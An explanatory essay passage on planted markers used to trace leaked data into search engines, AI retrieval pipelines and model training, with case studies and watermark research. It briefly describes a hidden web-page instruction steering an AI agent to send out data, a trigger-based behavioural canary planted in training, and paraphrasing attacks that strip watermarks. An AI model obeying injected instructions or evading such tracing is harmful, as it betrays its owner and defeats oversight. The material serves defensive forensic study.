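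Even if Google's filter worked perfectly, it would let through a blog post that quotes the string without any test questions, and Gemini would learn the string from that post. Gemini's ability to reproduce the string is therefore weak evidence that it trained on the tasks. If a model that had never seen a BIG-bench task had an even chance of reproducing the string, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 2.

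Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because Anthropic reports in the model's system card that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench canary, and sometimes whole collections of associated documents. Blair could not work out how the string got in. Anthropic acknowledges that formatting changes let some test documents get past its filters, which is one possible explanation. If the filter ran as described, something got around it, but the string alone doesn't show what.

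A separate test of the tasks' content is needed to find out whether a model has learned them. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays one for GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. Of 19 tasks tested, the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four, including a set of simple arithmetic problems and a measure of social bias. The recalled code is the evidence that the model learned those four tasks, and it would be equally strong evidence without the canary.

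Anthropic found similar evidence with no canary involved. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction. Its working led to 27,903 and 32,768, which add up to 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic read this as a sign of memorisation and found rephrased AIME questions and solutions in the training data.

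A company that marks its own files can avoid most of this trouble by never using a public string. A private marker that staff generate after the model's training data was collected can't be in the model's memory. If there is any doubt, staff can ask the same question several times with retrieval and web search switched off. If the marker still appears, it didn't come from the index in those runs.

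### What stays unproved

Forensic scientists treat where a trace came from and how it got there as separate questions. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* gives the example of a person whose DNA is on the handle of a knife used in a stabbing. Even if nobody disputes whose DNA it is, that person may only have shaken hands with the attacker. Whether what happened was a crime is a third question.

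*Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* explains why the later questions are harder. An expert who is asked whose blood is on a broken window mainly needs to know how rare the DNA profile is. Judging whether a man punched someone or only met him at a party also requires knowing how much DNA would be present anyway.

Ordinary traffic can also produce a hit. Suppose engineers at the company legitimately send passages from the study to the AI provider so often that the marker turns up there in 90% of weeks. Even if a theft would be certain to cause a hit, a hit in a given week then multiplies the odds of a theft that week by at most 1.11. The marker's random bits establish where the string came from, but they don't help the security team tell whether a theft occurred.

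A hit alone leaves six things open:

- Who moved the material. A log may give an account or an internet address, but an account isn't a person. A hidden instruction on a web page can make an AI agent send data out without its owner's knowledge, and the session would still belong to the owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* calls for a review before the AI provider acts against anyone.
- Which route it took. A hit at the provider shows where the text arrived. It may have come in a prompt that the pipeline assembled, in a file an employee uploaded or in the result of a tool call.
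- Whether anyone had permitted it. A marker in a chart would be expected at Ontario Power Generation's Canadian-hosted model, but at the main provider's image service it could mean a breach of Canadian data rules. Staff have to check the contracts and permissions in force on the day.
- How much crossed. The marker itself is the only certain minimum. Logged text around it raises that minimum, and so do several markers. If staff put a different one in each of ten chunks and three turn up together with their surrounding text, then at least parts of three chunks crossed.
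- Whether the model relied on it. A marker in the prompt shows that the model received the passage, but the answer may rest on another chunk or on training. Staff can remove the passage and ask again. They need to repeat both versions, because answers vary anyway: the main model in *AgentFairBench* returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical requests.
- Whether the material is harmful. An engineer who looks up a figure and a competitor who wants the whole study can cause identical hits. Staff added the marker themselves, so it carries no information about whether the text around it is benign or true.

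## What have planted markers shown in real disputes?

The best-known disputes over planted markers have usually been about how the material arrived and whether anyone did wrong by taking it. The accused side has seldom claimed that the match was a coincidence. Marking has ranged from four invented names in a directory to a separate secret in each of nearly two million messages. Finer marking has helped a good deal in showing how the material arrived, but much less in settling whether taking it was wrong.

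### Rural's invented subscribers

Feist wanted to sell one directory for an area served by eleven telephone companies. Ten licensed their listings, but Rural refused, so Feist used Rural's without permission. It dropped the listings outside its area and hired people to check the remaining 4,935. They often added a street address, which most of Rural's listings lacked. Even so, Feist printed the 1,309 identical listings, including the four invented ones.

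Without the four invented subscribers, the matches would have proved little. Two careful publishers who list the same subscribers independently should print the same names, towns and telephone numbers, so true listings would match almost as often without copying as with it. Nobody could have found the invented subscribers by asking around, and Feist's own checkers evidently missed them. We can reasonably infer that the other 1,305 matching listings also came from Rural, because whoever copied the four could not tell them from the rest.

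The lower courts ruled for Rural. The Supreme Court agreed that Feist had copied, but held that Rural also had to show that Feist had copied something original. A subscriber's name, town and number are facts, which Rural had collected but not created, and putting names in alphabetical order takes no creativity. The work of collecting the facts didn't make the listings original either. The Court considered the originality of all 1,309 listings together and did not address the invented ones separately.

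Forty invented subscribers would not have helped Rural more than four did, because the extra entries would only have added to the proof of copying. A company that finds its own figures in a competitor's chatbot may be in the same position under copyright law. It might still have a claim for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets, but it would have to prove other things, such as that the competitor broke a promise.

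### Google's invented searches

In the summer of 2010, Google's staff looked at searches for "torsorophy", a misspelling of tarsorrhaphy, an eyelid operation. Google corrected the spelling and listed pages about the operation. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, found nothing at first. Later it returned the same first result as Google, a Wikipedia page, but without offering the corrected spelling. After finding several similar cases, Google decided to plant markers to test whether Bing was copying its results.

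Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes how Google made up about 100 searches that hardly anyone would type and that returned few or no matches on Google or Bing. One was the meaningless string of letters in the headline of Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*. Google then wrote code that forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each search. The marker was the pairing of a nonsense word with a page, since the page itself was public and might turn up anywhere.

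In December, about 20 engineers ran the searches on laptops. eWeek's *Google: Yes, Microsoft Copies Our Search Results* reports that the laptops had a fresh copy of Windows and Microsoft's Internet Explorer 8, with the Bing Toolbar installed and the Suggested Sites feature turned on. The engineers typed each nonsense word into Google's home page and clicked the planted result. eWeek's *Microsoft's Bing is Copying Google Web-Search Results* reports that seven to nine of the roughly 100 pairings appeared in Bing within a few weeks.

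Nothing on the pages connected them with the nonsense words, so Bing is very unlikely to have produced even one of these pairings by itself. The test shows beyond reasonable doubt that information from Google's result pages reached Bing.

When Google made the accusation public on 1 February 2011, Microsoft denied cheating. *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results* (Mintz, 2011) reports Microsoft's position that it was using all the tools available to reduce Google's dominance. Microsoft said that some Internet Explorer users agree to share anonymous data about what they do online, and that this data was one of more than 1,000 signals in Bing's ranking. Google's Amit Singhal replied that the results had come directly from Google, however one defined copying.

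Microsoft probably did not get the pairing of search and result directly from Google. The pairing went from Google's server to an engineer's browser, and Microsoft's software most likely passed it on from there. That route could fairly be described as Microsoft taking Google's results, as Google might say, or learning from its own users, as Microsoft might say. The invented searches could not show which description was fairer.

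Different controls might have narrowed the disagreement. Engineers could have run some of the searches with the toolbar and Suggested Sites switched off, to confirm that these features carried the pairings. They could also have planted similar pairings in another website's search box. If Bing had picked those up at the same rate, the result would have supported Microsoft's account of a general system that learns from clicks. If Bing had picked up only Google's, the accusation that Microsoft had singled out a competitor would have looked much stronger.

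The test also could not measure how much Bing relied on Google. In a simplified form, a search engine gives each page a score for each search:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is a signal, such as how often the search words occur on the page or how many other sites link to it, and each w is the weight the search engine gives that signal. For a nonsense word, almost every signal linking the word to a page is zero. A few clicks from engineers may be the only signal left, in which case any weight above zero is enough to put the planted page first. On a search for used cars, the same clicks would be combined with hundreds of other signals and might change nothing. Google had chosen searches on which a small influence would look like a complete one. That is sensible for testing whether the influence exists, but the results provide very little evidence about ordinary searches. The torsorophy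 case is better evidence about those because people do make such spelling mistakes, though that search is still very rare.

More than 90% of the planted pairings never appeared, and Google said it didn't know why. Under these conditions, the test had a sensitivity of about 8%. If each pairing had an independent 8% chance of appearing, a test with ten searches would have found nothing 43% of the time, and Google might have dropped a correct suspicion. With 100 searches, the chance of finding nothing falls to about one in 4,000.

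### Reddit's test post

Google's trap left the route open to argument. Fourteen years later, the discussion site Reddit tried to rule out every route but one.

Reddit licenses its users' posts to some AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, but not to Perplexity, whose "answer engine" is a retrieval pipeline that answers questions from material on the web. In May 2024 Reddit told Perplexity to stop scraping its site. Perplexity replied that it was not training AI models on Reddit's content and that it would respect Reddit's robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated visitors may fetch from a website. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court on 22 October, alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose forty-fold after that.

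Reddit suspected that Perplexity was getting Reddit posts from Google's search results, through companies that copy those results in bulk. To check, Reddit published a test post that, by its account, only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's text. Reddit compared the post to a marked banknote and sued Perplexity and three suppliers of scraping services: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy.

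If the post was as isolated as Reddit says, the result is strong evidence that its text went from Reddit to Google and from Google's results to Perplexity. The text almost certainly came through retrieval rather than the model's memory, because companies don't normally train and release a new language model within hours of a post appearing. This is consistent with what Perplexity told Reddit in 2024. A company that takes posts from Google's result pages can truthfully say that it doesn't train on them and, if it words the claim carefully, that its crawler obeys Reddit's robots.txt.

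The inference depends on the post having been accessible only to Google's crawler, which the complaint addresses in one sentence. Reddit could support that claim with server logs listing every request for the post between its publication and Perplexity's answer. The wording of the questions also matters, because if a question quoted the post, Perplexity might have simply repeated the quote. A second post, hidden from all crawlers including Google's, would have been a useful control. If Perplexity had reproduced that one too, Reddit would have had to look for a leak that didn't involve Google.

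Even with perfect isolation, the post can't identify who fetched the text. Reddit's own wording is that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" scraped Google's results. For the scrapers' role it relies on other evidence. SerpApi's website names Perplexity as a customer, and figures that Reddit obtained from Google by subpoena put the number of result pages with Reddit content that the three scrapers opened between 1 and 13 July 2025 at about 3.1 billion:

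| Company | Result pages with Reddit content |
|---|---|
| SerpApi | 1.84 billion |
| Oxylabs | 0.78 billion |
| AWMProxy | 0.48 billion |

These numbers make it plausible that one of the three picked up the post, but they don't show which one did, or whether Perplexity got it from somebody else. With Google's help, Reddit could have shown each scraper a slightly different version of the post, as Seiden and colleagues did with details on their websites for each visitor. The version in Perplexity's answer would then have pointed to a supplier.

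Whitford (2026) reported on 31 July 2026, in *Reddit's US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*, that Judge Paul A. Engelmayer had allowed Reddit to pursue its main claims against Perplexity and SerpApi. The companies had asked him to dismiss an amended complaint. When a US court considers such a request, it assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore did not find that Perplexity had reproduced the test post, or that SerpApi had scraped anything. Those questions come later, when both sides can produce evidence.

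The judge ruled mostly on questions of law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Google's SearchGuard system is meant to keep automated programs away from its search results, partly by setting puzzles that people can solve more easily than software. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access to results that anyone can read. The judge disagreed, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. He compared the system to a door that uses facial recognition to open only for the people who live in a house.

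The judge also thought it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran them. He allowed the claim that SerpApi supplied a tool for bypassing SearchGuard to proceed, along with a claim of civil conspiracy. He dismissed another DMCA claim because SearchGuard controls who can see the results, not what people do with them afterwards. He also dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because he considered them copyright claims in substance.

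SerpApi argued that the snippets in search results are too short for copyright to protect. The argument echoes *Feist*, which concerned telephone listings, but a Reddit comment is a stronger candidate for protection than a telephone number. The judge answered that excerpts of several sentences are unlike names or slogans, and that at least some of them could be creative enough to protect.

How the text was obtained matters more under the law that applies here than it did in Rural's case. Rural had to show that the copied text was original, whereas Reddit has to show that someone got past SearchGuard to reach the text. The test post is only indirect evidence of this, because its words would look the same in Perplexity's answer whether a program had defeated SearchGuard or a person had opened the results in a browser and pasted them in. The short delay makes manual copying unlikely for a service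 that answers questions automatically, but direct evidence has to come from how the scraping tool works. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool hides behind other internet addresses and presents itself as an ordinary browser.

### The Alberta voter list

Reddit had one post and one suspected route, whereas an election agency gives the same list to several political parties, any of which could pass it on.

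The Centurion Project, a group that wants Alberta to leave Canada, put a database online with the names and addresses of nearly three million Albertans. In April 2026, Elections Alberta, which runs the province's elections, traced the database to a copy of the official voter list that it had lawfully given to the Republican Party of Alberta, which also favours independence. On 30 April a judge in Edmonton ordered the group to take the database down, according to rdnewsNOW's *Elections Alberta investigating illegal use, obtaining of provincial voter list* (2026).

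Culture Alberta, a local website, reports the agency's explanation that every copy of the voter list it hands out contains unique security features. These could be invented voters or small variations in real entries. The same article says that the number of records in the database matched the province's latest count of voters. That match suggests that the database came from the current official list, but it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of which recipient was the source, because everyone who had received that list had the same real voters. Only the features unique to the party's copy could distinguish it from the others.

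The group had published almost the entire list, which made tracing easier. Suppose an agency puts five invented voters in each copy. A complete copy contains all five, but a random tenth of the list would have only a 41% chance of containing at least one, and a single town's voters might include none.

The unique features are good evidence that the database came from the party's copy, but they can't show how the list got from the party to the Centurion Project. The database would contain the same features whether a party official handed the list over, a volunteer took it without asking, or someone broke into an account. If the party's leaders denied passing on the list, the markers would not prove them wrong.

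The agency's own systems were another possible source, because whoever makes the marked copies must have a record of the marks and may keep the copies too. FIPA (2026), a privacy organisation in British Columbia, reports that Elections Alberta has stated that nobody breached its databases or systems. The case that the party's copy was the source depends on this claim, which rests on the agency's security records, not on the markers.

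Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) describes unauthorised use of the party's copy by the Centurion Project but does not accuse the party of leaking it. On the same day, the federal police said they were investigating whether anyone had committed an offence in distributing or handling the information (Alberta RCMP, 2026). The judge's order doesn't resolve that question, since a court can have private data taken offline without first deciding who improperly shared it.

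The agency has also had difficulty finding out how far the list spread. Global News reports that the agency had sent 566 cease-and-desist letters and believed the group might not have named everyone who had used the database. The original markers are of limited help because anyone who copied the whole database copied them too. If the list turns up on another website, the agency will trace it to the Republican Party's copy again but won't learn who took it from the Centurion Project.

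### Dragos's two million prompts

Between July and November 2026, a team at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million separately marked prompts to AI services and waited to see whether anyone would use the secrets inside them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored "zero data retention", a setting under which they promise to store neither the prompt nor the answer.

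Many applications send their prompts through a router, such as OpenRouter, which offers many models through one account and chooses a hosting provider for each request. The provider may pass the request on, perhaps to a reseller with a lower price. Each company along the way can read the full prompt, including any documents a retrieval pipeline has added to it.

According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, every request contained a web address made for that request, a fake login, and a real Amazon cloud key for an empty account. The team could therefore look up a stolen key and find which prompt had contained it, which model the prompt was for, and which route Dragos had chosen. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* concludes that any use of a secret proved that someone had read the prompt. That is right if Dragos kept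 its own list of secrets safe and "someone" includes software.

A single stolen key leaves every company on its route under suspicion, but comparing overlapping routes can narrow the list. Suppose Dragos sends 2,000 prompts through a router, each containing a different key, with 1,000 going to provider A and 1,000 to provider B. Thieves later use 50 keys from A's group and none from B's. If they had taken keys at random from the router, which handled both groups, the chance that all 50 would come from A's group would be less than one in 10^15. The keys were therefore probably stolen at A or beyond it.

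That figure is calculated as if the 50 thefts were independent, but real thefts may not be. An intruder at the router who copied one batch of traffic while only A's prompts were passing through would leave the same pattern. Alternating prompts between A and B makes this explanation less likely, and so does finding the same difference week after week.

Dragos mapped about 2,000 of the routes using nested error messages, in which one company's error report contains another's, and image fetches. If a prompt includes the address of an image on the tester's own server, and a machine downloads the image, the download reveals that machine's internet address. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the team couldn't identify, so Dragos knew which provider it had asked for on those routes, but not everyone who had received the prompt.

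In the worst case, thieves took about 200 Amazon keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They also searched the accounts for stored files and tried to give themselves more access. Security software sometimes tests a key it finds to see whether it still works, which could explain a single login attempt but not this pattern of use.

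Visits to the planted web addresses are harder to interpret because software opens links too, but timing and place can help. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices opened later. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that one link ended up in a company's internal chat in China. An automatic check of an incoming prompt would normally open a link within seconds and wouldn't post it in a chat.

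Some visits came days after Dragos had sent a prompt with zero data retention switched on, so someone must have kept the link. It may have been the provider, in breach of its promise, but it may equally have been a reseller further along or an intruder who copied the prompt in transit. Moore's explanation, quoted by Cybernews, is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". If so, a company can honour the setting on its own servers and still send the text to another company that doesn't.

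Resellers on one marketplace could also read and keep customers' prompts without breaking in, using the marketplace's standard logging tools. The planted secrets can't show whether this was misconduct, because that depends on what the marketplace had promised its customers.

OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its systems and that the leaks had happened at providers. It removed three providers, notified customers who might have been affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. It will also run its own tests like Dragos's to see where providers send requests.

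Three hosting companies published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, from a Spanish-language technology site, summarises:

| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts | Three models, June and July |
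| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained credentials from it | One DeepSeek model, 21–22 October and possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to the model maker MiniMax | MiniMax models, 28 May to 11 November |

A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models voluntarily while it tested its security.

Press reports disagree about who was removed. ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three. It also reports that nothing ties the published explanations to the removals. The explanations also don't fit well with Moore's count of three breaches, because Novita describes a mistake rather than an intrusion. That could explain why someone in China opened a link, but probably not why thieves were trying out Amazon keys.

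Phala's dates overlap with the theft of the 200 keys, which is suggestive, but other providers were handling prompts in the same weeks. Dragos can check the match against its own records, which list the route for each stolen key, but anyone with only the press reports can't.

The test gives little indication of the overall leak rate. Two hundred keys from two million prompts is one in 10,000, but the thefts were concentrated at particular providers, so their customers faced a much higher risk and customers of other providers may have faced none. Thieves may also have copied many prompts without trying the keys. As Techno-Science points out, the test does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations.

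Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the bait. The planted secrets can't confirm this, but it is a fair inference because the providers processed the test prompts alongside ordinary traffic, and a thief who could tell the two apart would have had good reason to avoid the bait.

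## Can a marker still be recognised after the text has been rewritten?

A random string rarely survives when a language model paraphrases a passage. If an employee asks what the Ontario study found, the model can report the finding without the string. Allowing for a few wrong characters in the match doesn't help, because the answer contains no version of the string. A marker can last only if it is part of something the rewriting keeps. Researchers have tried putting markers in the choice of words, the meaning of the text, and the patterns a model learns when a provider trains it on the text.

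A pipeline can leak a great deal of information without copying any wording. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval pipelines, also tested a pipeline with a filter against repeated runs of source text. The filter cut the copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to the answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. A 20-token marker string would not have appeared in the output with those facts.

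Ordinary processing can also destroy a string, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists several ways: speech recognition may transcribe a reference code wrongly, an agent may summarise a web page before reading it, and long conversations get shortened as they go. In its tests without evasion, an exact search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's responses.

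The results were worse when a second language model stripped tracking data from web responses before the agent saw them. Identifiers in file names got through 90% of the time, compared with 24% for those in a page's metadata tags. The agent needs file names, so a filter designed to preserve useful content tends to leave them unchanged. Markers that contain no fixed string also tend to survive when they are part of content the agent needs.

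### Watermarks in the choice of words

A common kind of watermark is added while a language model generates text. Before each token, the software uses a secret key, and often the last few tokens, to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing unusual, but over a long text the favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance. Anyone with the key can repeat the division at each position and count the favoured tokens.

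Let T be the number of tokens in the text, γ the favoured share of the vocabulary and g the number of favoured tokens in the text. The test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is how many more favoured tokens the text contains than unmarked text would on average. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance. A table of the normal distribution converts z into a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high.

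Suppose γ is 0.25 and a chatbot gives an answer of 400 tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 8.7. If the answer contains 112, z is 1.4. About one unmarked answer in twelve would score that high, so the result is too weak to support an accusation against the chatbot's owner.

If the document owner asks 100 questions and pools the answers, and favoured tokens still appear at a rate of 28%, the pooled text contains 11,200 of them out of 40,000 tokens. The expected number is 10,000 with a standard deviation of 87, so z is 13.9. The score grows with the square root of the amount of text, so a trace too weak to see in one answer can be unmistakable in 100. Even a rate of 26% would give a z of 4.6.

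Pooling is necessary because the chatbot's model usually has no watermark of its own. The model reuses some of the words and short phrases from a watermarked passage, so only part of the pattern reaches the answer.

### Ward

Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2025) used this test in *WARD* to check whether a chatbot was retrieving from an owner's documents without permission. A watermarked model first rewrote each of the owner's 200 documents. The researchers then asked the chatbot one question about each document and pooled the answers.

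The test articles were about invented people and events, so the chatbot's model could not have learned about them in training. In the harder version, the chatbot's collection held 3,000 articles, with several on each subject. This overlap matters because newspapers often report the same facts, and a chatbot could have retrieved them from any of the papers. A simpler method, based on questions that only the owner's document was supposed to answer, wrongly flagged the chatbot every time in one version of the harder test.

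Ward gave the right verdict in every main test, with three language models and with or without an instruction to avoid copying sources. It needed at most 80 questions, which cost less than a dollar. It was also always right in a separate test with an ordinary search component, which fetched the intended document for 93.6% of questions. It also worked despite a filter that stopped the model from copying ten tokens in a row.

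The threshold was a z of 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. That rate comes from the formula and is reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold. The experiments were too small to confirm it. The main tests included 60 runs in which the chatbot didn't have the documents, and none produced a false accusation, which shows only that the rate is probably below 5%.

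There is slight evidence that the p-values were too small. At least three of the 60 runs had p-values below 0.01, whereas accurate p-values would fall that low in an average of 0.6 runs out of 60. But the lowest was 0.0014, more than 40 times the threshold.

The test assumes that each token is separate evidence, so Ward counts a phrase only once, even if a chatbot repeats it in 50 answers. The test also assumes that the pattern can reach the answer only through the retrieved documents. Jovanović and colleagues found that false positives rose sharply when they based the questions on the watermarked versions, because the questions themselves introduced the pattern. An owner should therefore keep a copy of the original text and write the questions from it.

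Documents missing from the chatbot weaken the result, since answers about them add unmarked text to the pool. If the chatbot has only a fifth of the documents, the excess of favoured tokens falls to about a fifth, and so does z. The owner would then need 25 times as much text to reach the same z.

In the easier of two experiments on this, Ward still worked with only 20% of the documents present. In the harder one, errors began when the share present fell to 80%. The paper calls these errors false positives, but they look like misses, because missing documents raise the p-value. They are not evidence that Ward wrongly flags innocent providers when only a few documents are present.

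### Watermarked decoy documents

Ward changes the wording of every document, which may be unacceptable for a contract or a regulatory filing. *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the originals unchanged and adds decoy documents. A language model identifies the topic and style of a real document and generates fictional people or things that would fit. A watermarked model then writes an article about them.

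Nobody else has written about the invented subjects, so a question about one should retrieve the right decoy. This worked for all 500 decoys in a test where the chatbot also had about eight million web documents. The table shows how often each method detected a medical collection, with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

| Questions asked | Watermarked decoys | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 14.8% |
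| 4 | 85.0% | 33.6% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 52.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 79.2% |

The 12 questions here are not directly comparable with the 80 that Ward needed in its own tests. A 1% false-positive rate is about 300 times higher than the rate behind Ward's usual threshold, so meeting it takes less text. The comparison within the table is fairer, and it favours the decoys.

The difference was much larger for forum posts about Mathematica, a program for technical computing. Such text leaves little choice of wording, because replacing a command with a synonym would break the code. With ten questions, Ward detected the collection in 4.9% of cases, while the decoys again detected it in 100%.

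A decoy hit is direct evidence only that the chatbot has the decoy. That it also has the real documents is an inference, like inferring from Rural's four invented subscribers that the other 1,305 listings were copied too. The inference is reasonable if the owner released the decoys only as part of the collection. But a thief who picks out 30 useful reports may take none of the decoys, and the test will then find nothing.

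### Invented facts

Both watermark methods rely on the chatbot's model keeping some of the original wording. A thief can remove more of that wording by having another model paraphrase the documents first. Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINELRAG*, tried this on a medical collection. Ward's z fell from 3.40 to −0.44, and the score for watermarked decoys fell from 2.84 to 0.81. Both scores were weak to begin with, below Ward's usual threshold. But on a financial collection the decoy score fell from a strong 5.93 to −0.51, so paraphrasing can remove a clear signal too.

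SentinelRAG is described as a watermark for databases, but it relies on facts instead of word choice. A language model invents things that would fit the collection, such as a drug called "Xylophine-9" with its own medical uses. A secret key selects 50 of these inventions from a pool of 500, and the model writes a document about each. To test a chatbot, the owner asks, for example, what the drug is for, and another model judges whether the answer agrees with the invented fact.

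When the marker is a planted fact about what a drug treats, a useful paraphrase has to keep that fact, even if it changes all the other wording. Before paraphrasing, 39 to 49 of the 50 questions returned the planted fact, depending on the collection. After paraphrasing, 26 to 47 did. Even 26 matches would be extremely unlikely by chance.

The calculation depends on how often a chatbot without the documents would happen to give a matching answer. If that probability is p₀, and m of n questions produce a match, then

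p-value = Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The researchers asked unmarked systems 200 questions for each pairing of collection and model. At most 1% of the answers matched, so they set p₀ at 2% to be cautious. Two matches in four questions then give a p-value of 0.002.

An earlier method, RAG-WM, uses false statements about real things as markers, for example that aspirin treats diabetes. Unmarked systems gave matching answers up to 29% of the time, so the researchers set p₀ at 30%. With four questions, three matches then give a p-value of 0.08, and all four must match for it to fall below 0.01. This largely explains why SentinelRAG succeeded more than 99% of the time with four questions and RAG-WM only about 85%. Inventing the drug as well as its use makes an accidental match much less likely.

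The tests covered collections of 2,900 to 8.8 million documents. The number of inventions needed hardly depends on the size of the collection, but it does depend on the share the thief takes. A random tenth would contain five of the 50 inventions on average. Five is also the minimum for detection when the owner asks about all 50, so the calculated chance of success is 56%. In the experiments with a tenth of each collection, SentinelRAG succeeded on three of the four collections.

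Checking every claim against the web is a more thorough defense for the thief. In one test, an AI agent told to ignore anything the web didn't confirm suppressed enough invented details to prevent detection on one collection. But it also rejected 72% of ordinary questions there, because much of a private collection isn't on the web either. A thief who wants to sell answers from the documents would lose most of the documents' value.

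The inventions can also cause trouble for the owner. With 50 of them among 1,000 documents, about 10% of ordinary searches returned a different set of documents. The researchers also didn't check systematically that the invented names were unused. A medical publisher would have to check this, and recheck it from time to time, because a company could later give a real drug the same name.

*Who Stole Your Data?* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner can add distinctive information to each document and then watermark its wording. If a paraphrase removes the watermark, the added information may still be there.

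### Ordinary properties in combination

The agent-tracing proposal plants combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood, instead of conspicuous inventions. The AI provider searches its logs for these combinations in the model's input, so the model's answer doesn't have to preserve them. Ward instead questioned a chatbot and had to rely on its answers.

The agent's owner can still rewrite the text before it reaches the provider. *Who Owns This Agent?* tested general rephrasing and a targeted attack. In the targeted attack, the attacker knew the full list of possible properties and altered every one they found, but didn't know which five the investigator had planted. The last column gives the rate of false matches on unmarked, unrewritten material.

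| Material | No rewriting | Rephrased | Targeted attack | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Web pages held up best because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, so an attacker who alters one instance may miss the others. Conversations are short and may show a property only once. Planting nine properties instead of five raised the share of conversations the provider could still recognise after the targeted attack to 84.7%. The attack also made messages more than twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Losing that many names and numbers could be a serious handicap for someone running a scam by chat.

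The results for web pages and hacking exercises may be too favourable. In both, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, and a longer text gives the classifier more chances to find any given property. The researchers ran no comparison at equal lengths, so some of the difference between the detection and false-match rates may be due to length rather than the marker.

### Markers in a model's behaviour

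A company may be willing to let an AI provider read its documents to answer questions, but not to train future models on them. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could detect such training. They studied reinforcement learning from feedback, in which a provider uses ratings of past answers to make a model produce more answers like those people liked.

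This training changes a model's style more than it teaches the model to recite text, so planted strings are a poor test for it. When the researchers tried random strings, the method was barely better than guessing. Given a model trained on the documents and one that wasn't, it would pick the one trained on them 54% of the time.

One kind of marker is a behaviour that the model may learn in training. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare trigger, asks the model to add a flourish, such as a row of emoji, when the trigger is present, and gives good ratings to answers with the flourish. A provider that trains on both the documents and the ratings may teach the model to connect the trigger with the flourish. If the provider leaves the documents out, the training data lacks the trigger and the model has little chance to learn the connection.

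To check a later model, the auditor takes pairs of documents that differ only in the trigger and computes

s = average of [log p(flourish | with trigger) − log p(flourish | without trigger)]

If the trigger makes no difference, s is about zero. For models trained on one set of documents, s was about 0.08, which means the trigger made the flourish roughly 8% more likely. Nobody would notice that by reading answers, so the auditor needs either the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't disclose, or a very large number of sampled answers.

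For each of two tasks, the researchers trained 100 small models, half of them on the documents. At a 10% false-positive rate, the test detected 67% of the violations in a question-answering task and 60% in a meeting-summary task, though the first figure is uncertain (interval 33% to 77%). The planted examples made up 1% of the training data, which would be about 310 in a set of 31,000. The signal disappeared when they made up less than 0.1%.

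A detection rate of 67% and a false-positive rate of 10% give a likelihood ratio of 6.7. If the auditor initially thought a violation was 50% likely, a hit raises the probability to 87%, the figure the paper reports. If the auditor initially thought it was 10% likely, a hit raises it to only 43%. A 43% probability may justify asking the provider for its training records, but it is a weak basis for a public accusation. Chen and colleagues describe the result as statistical evidence, not as proof that the provider misused any particular document.

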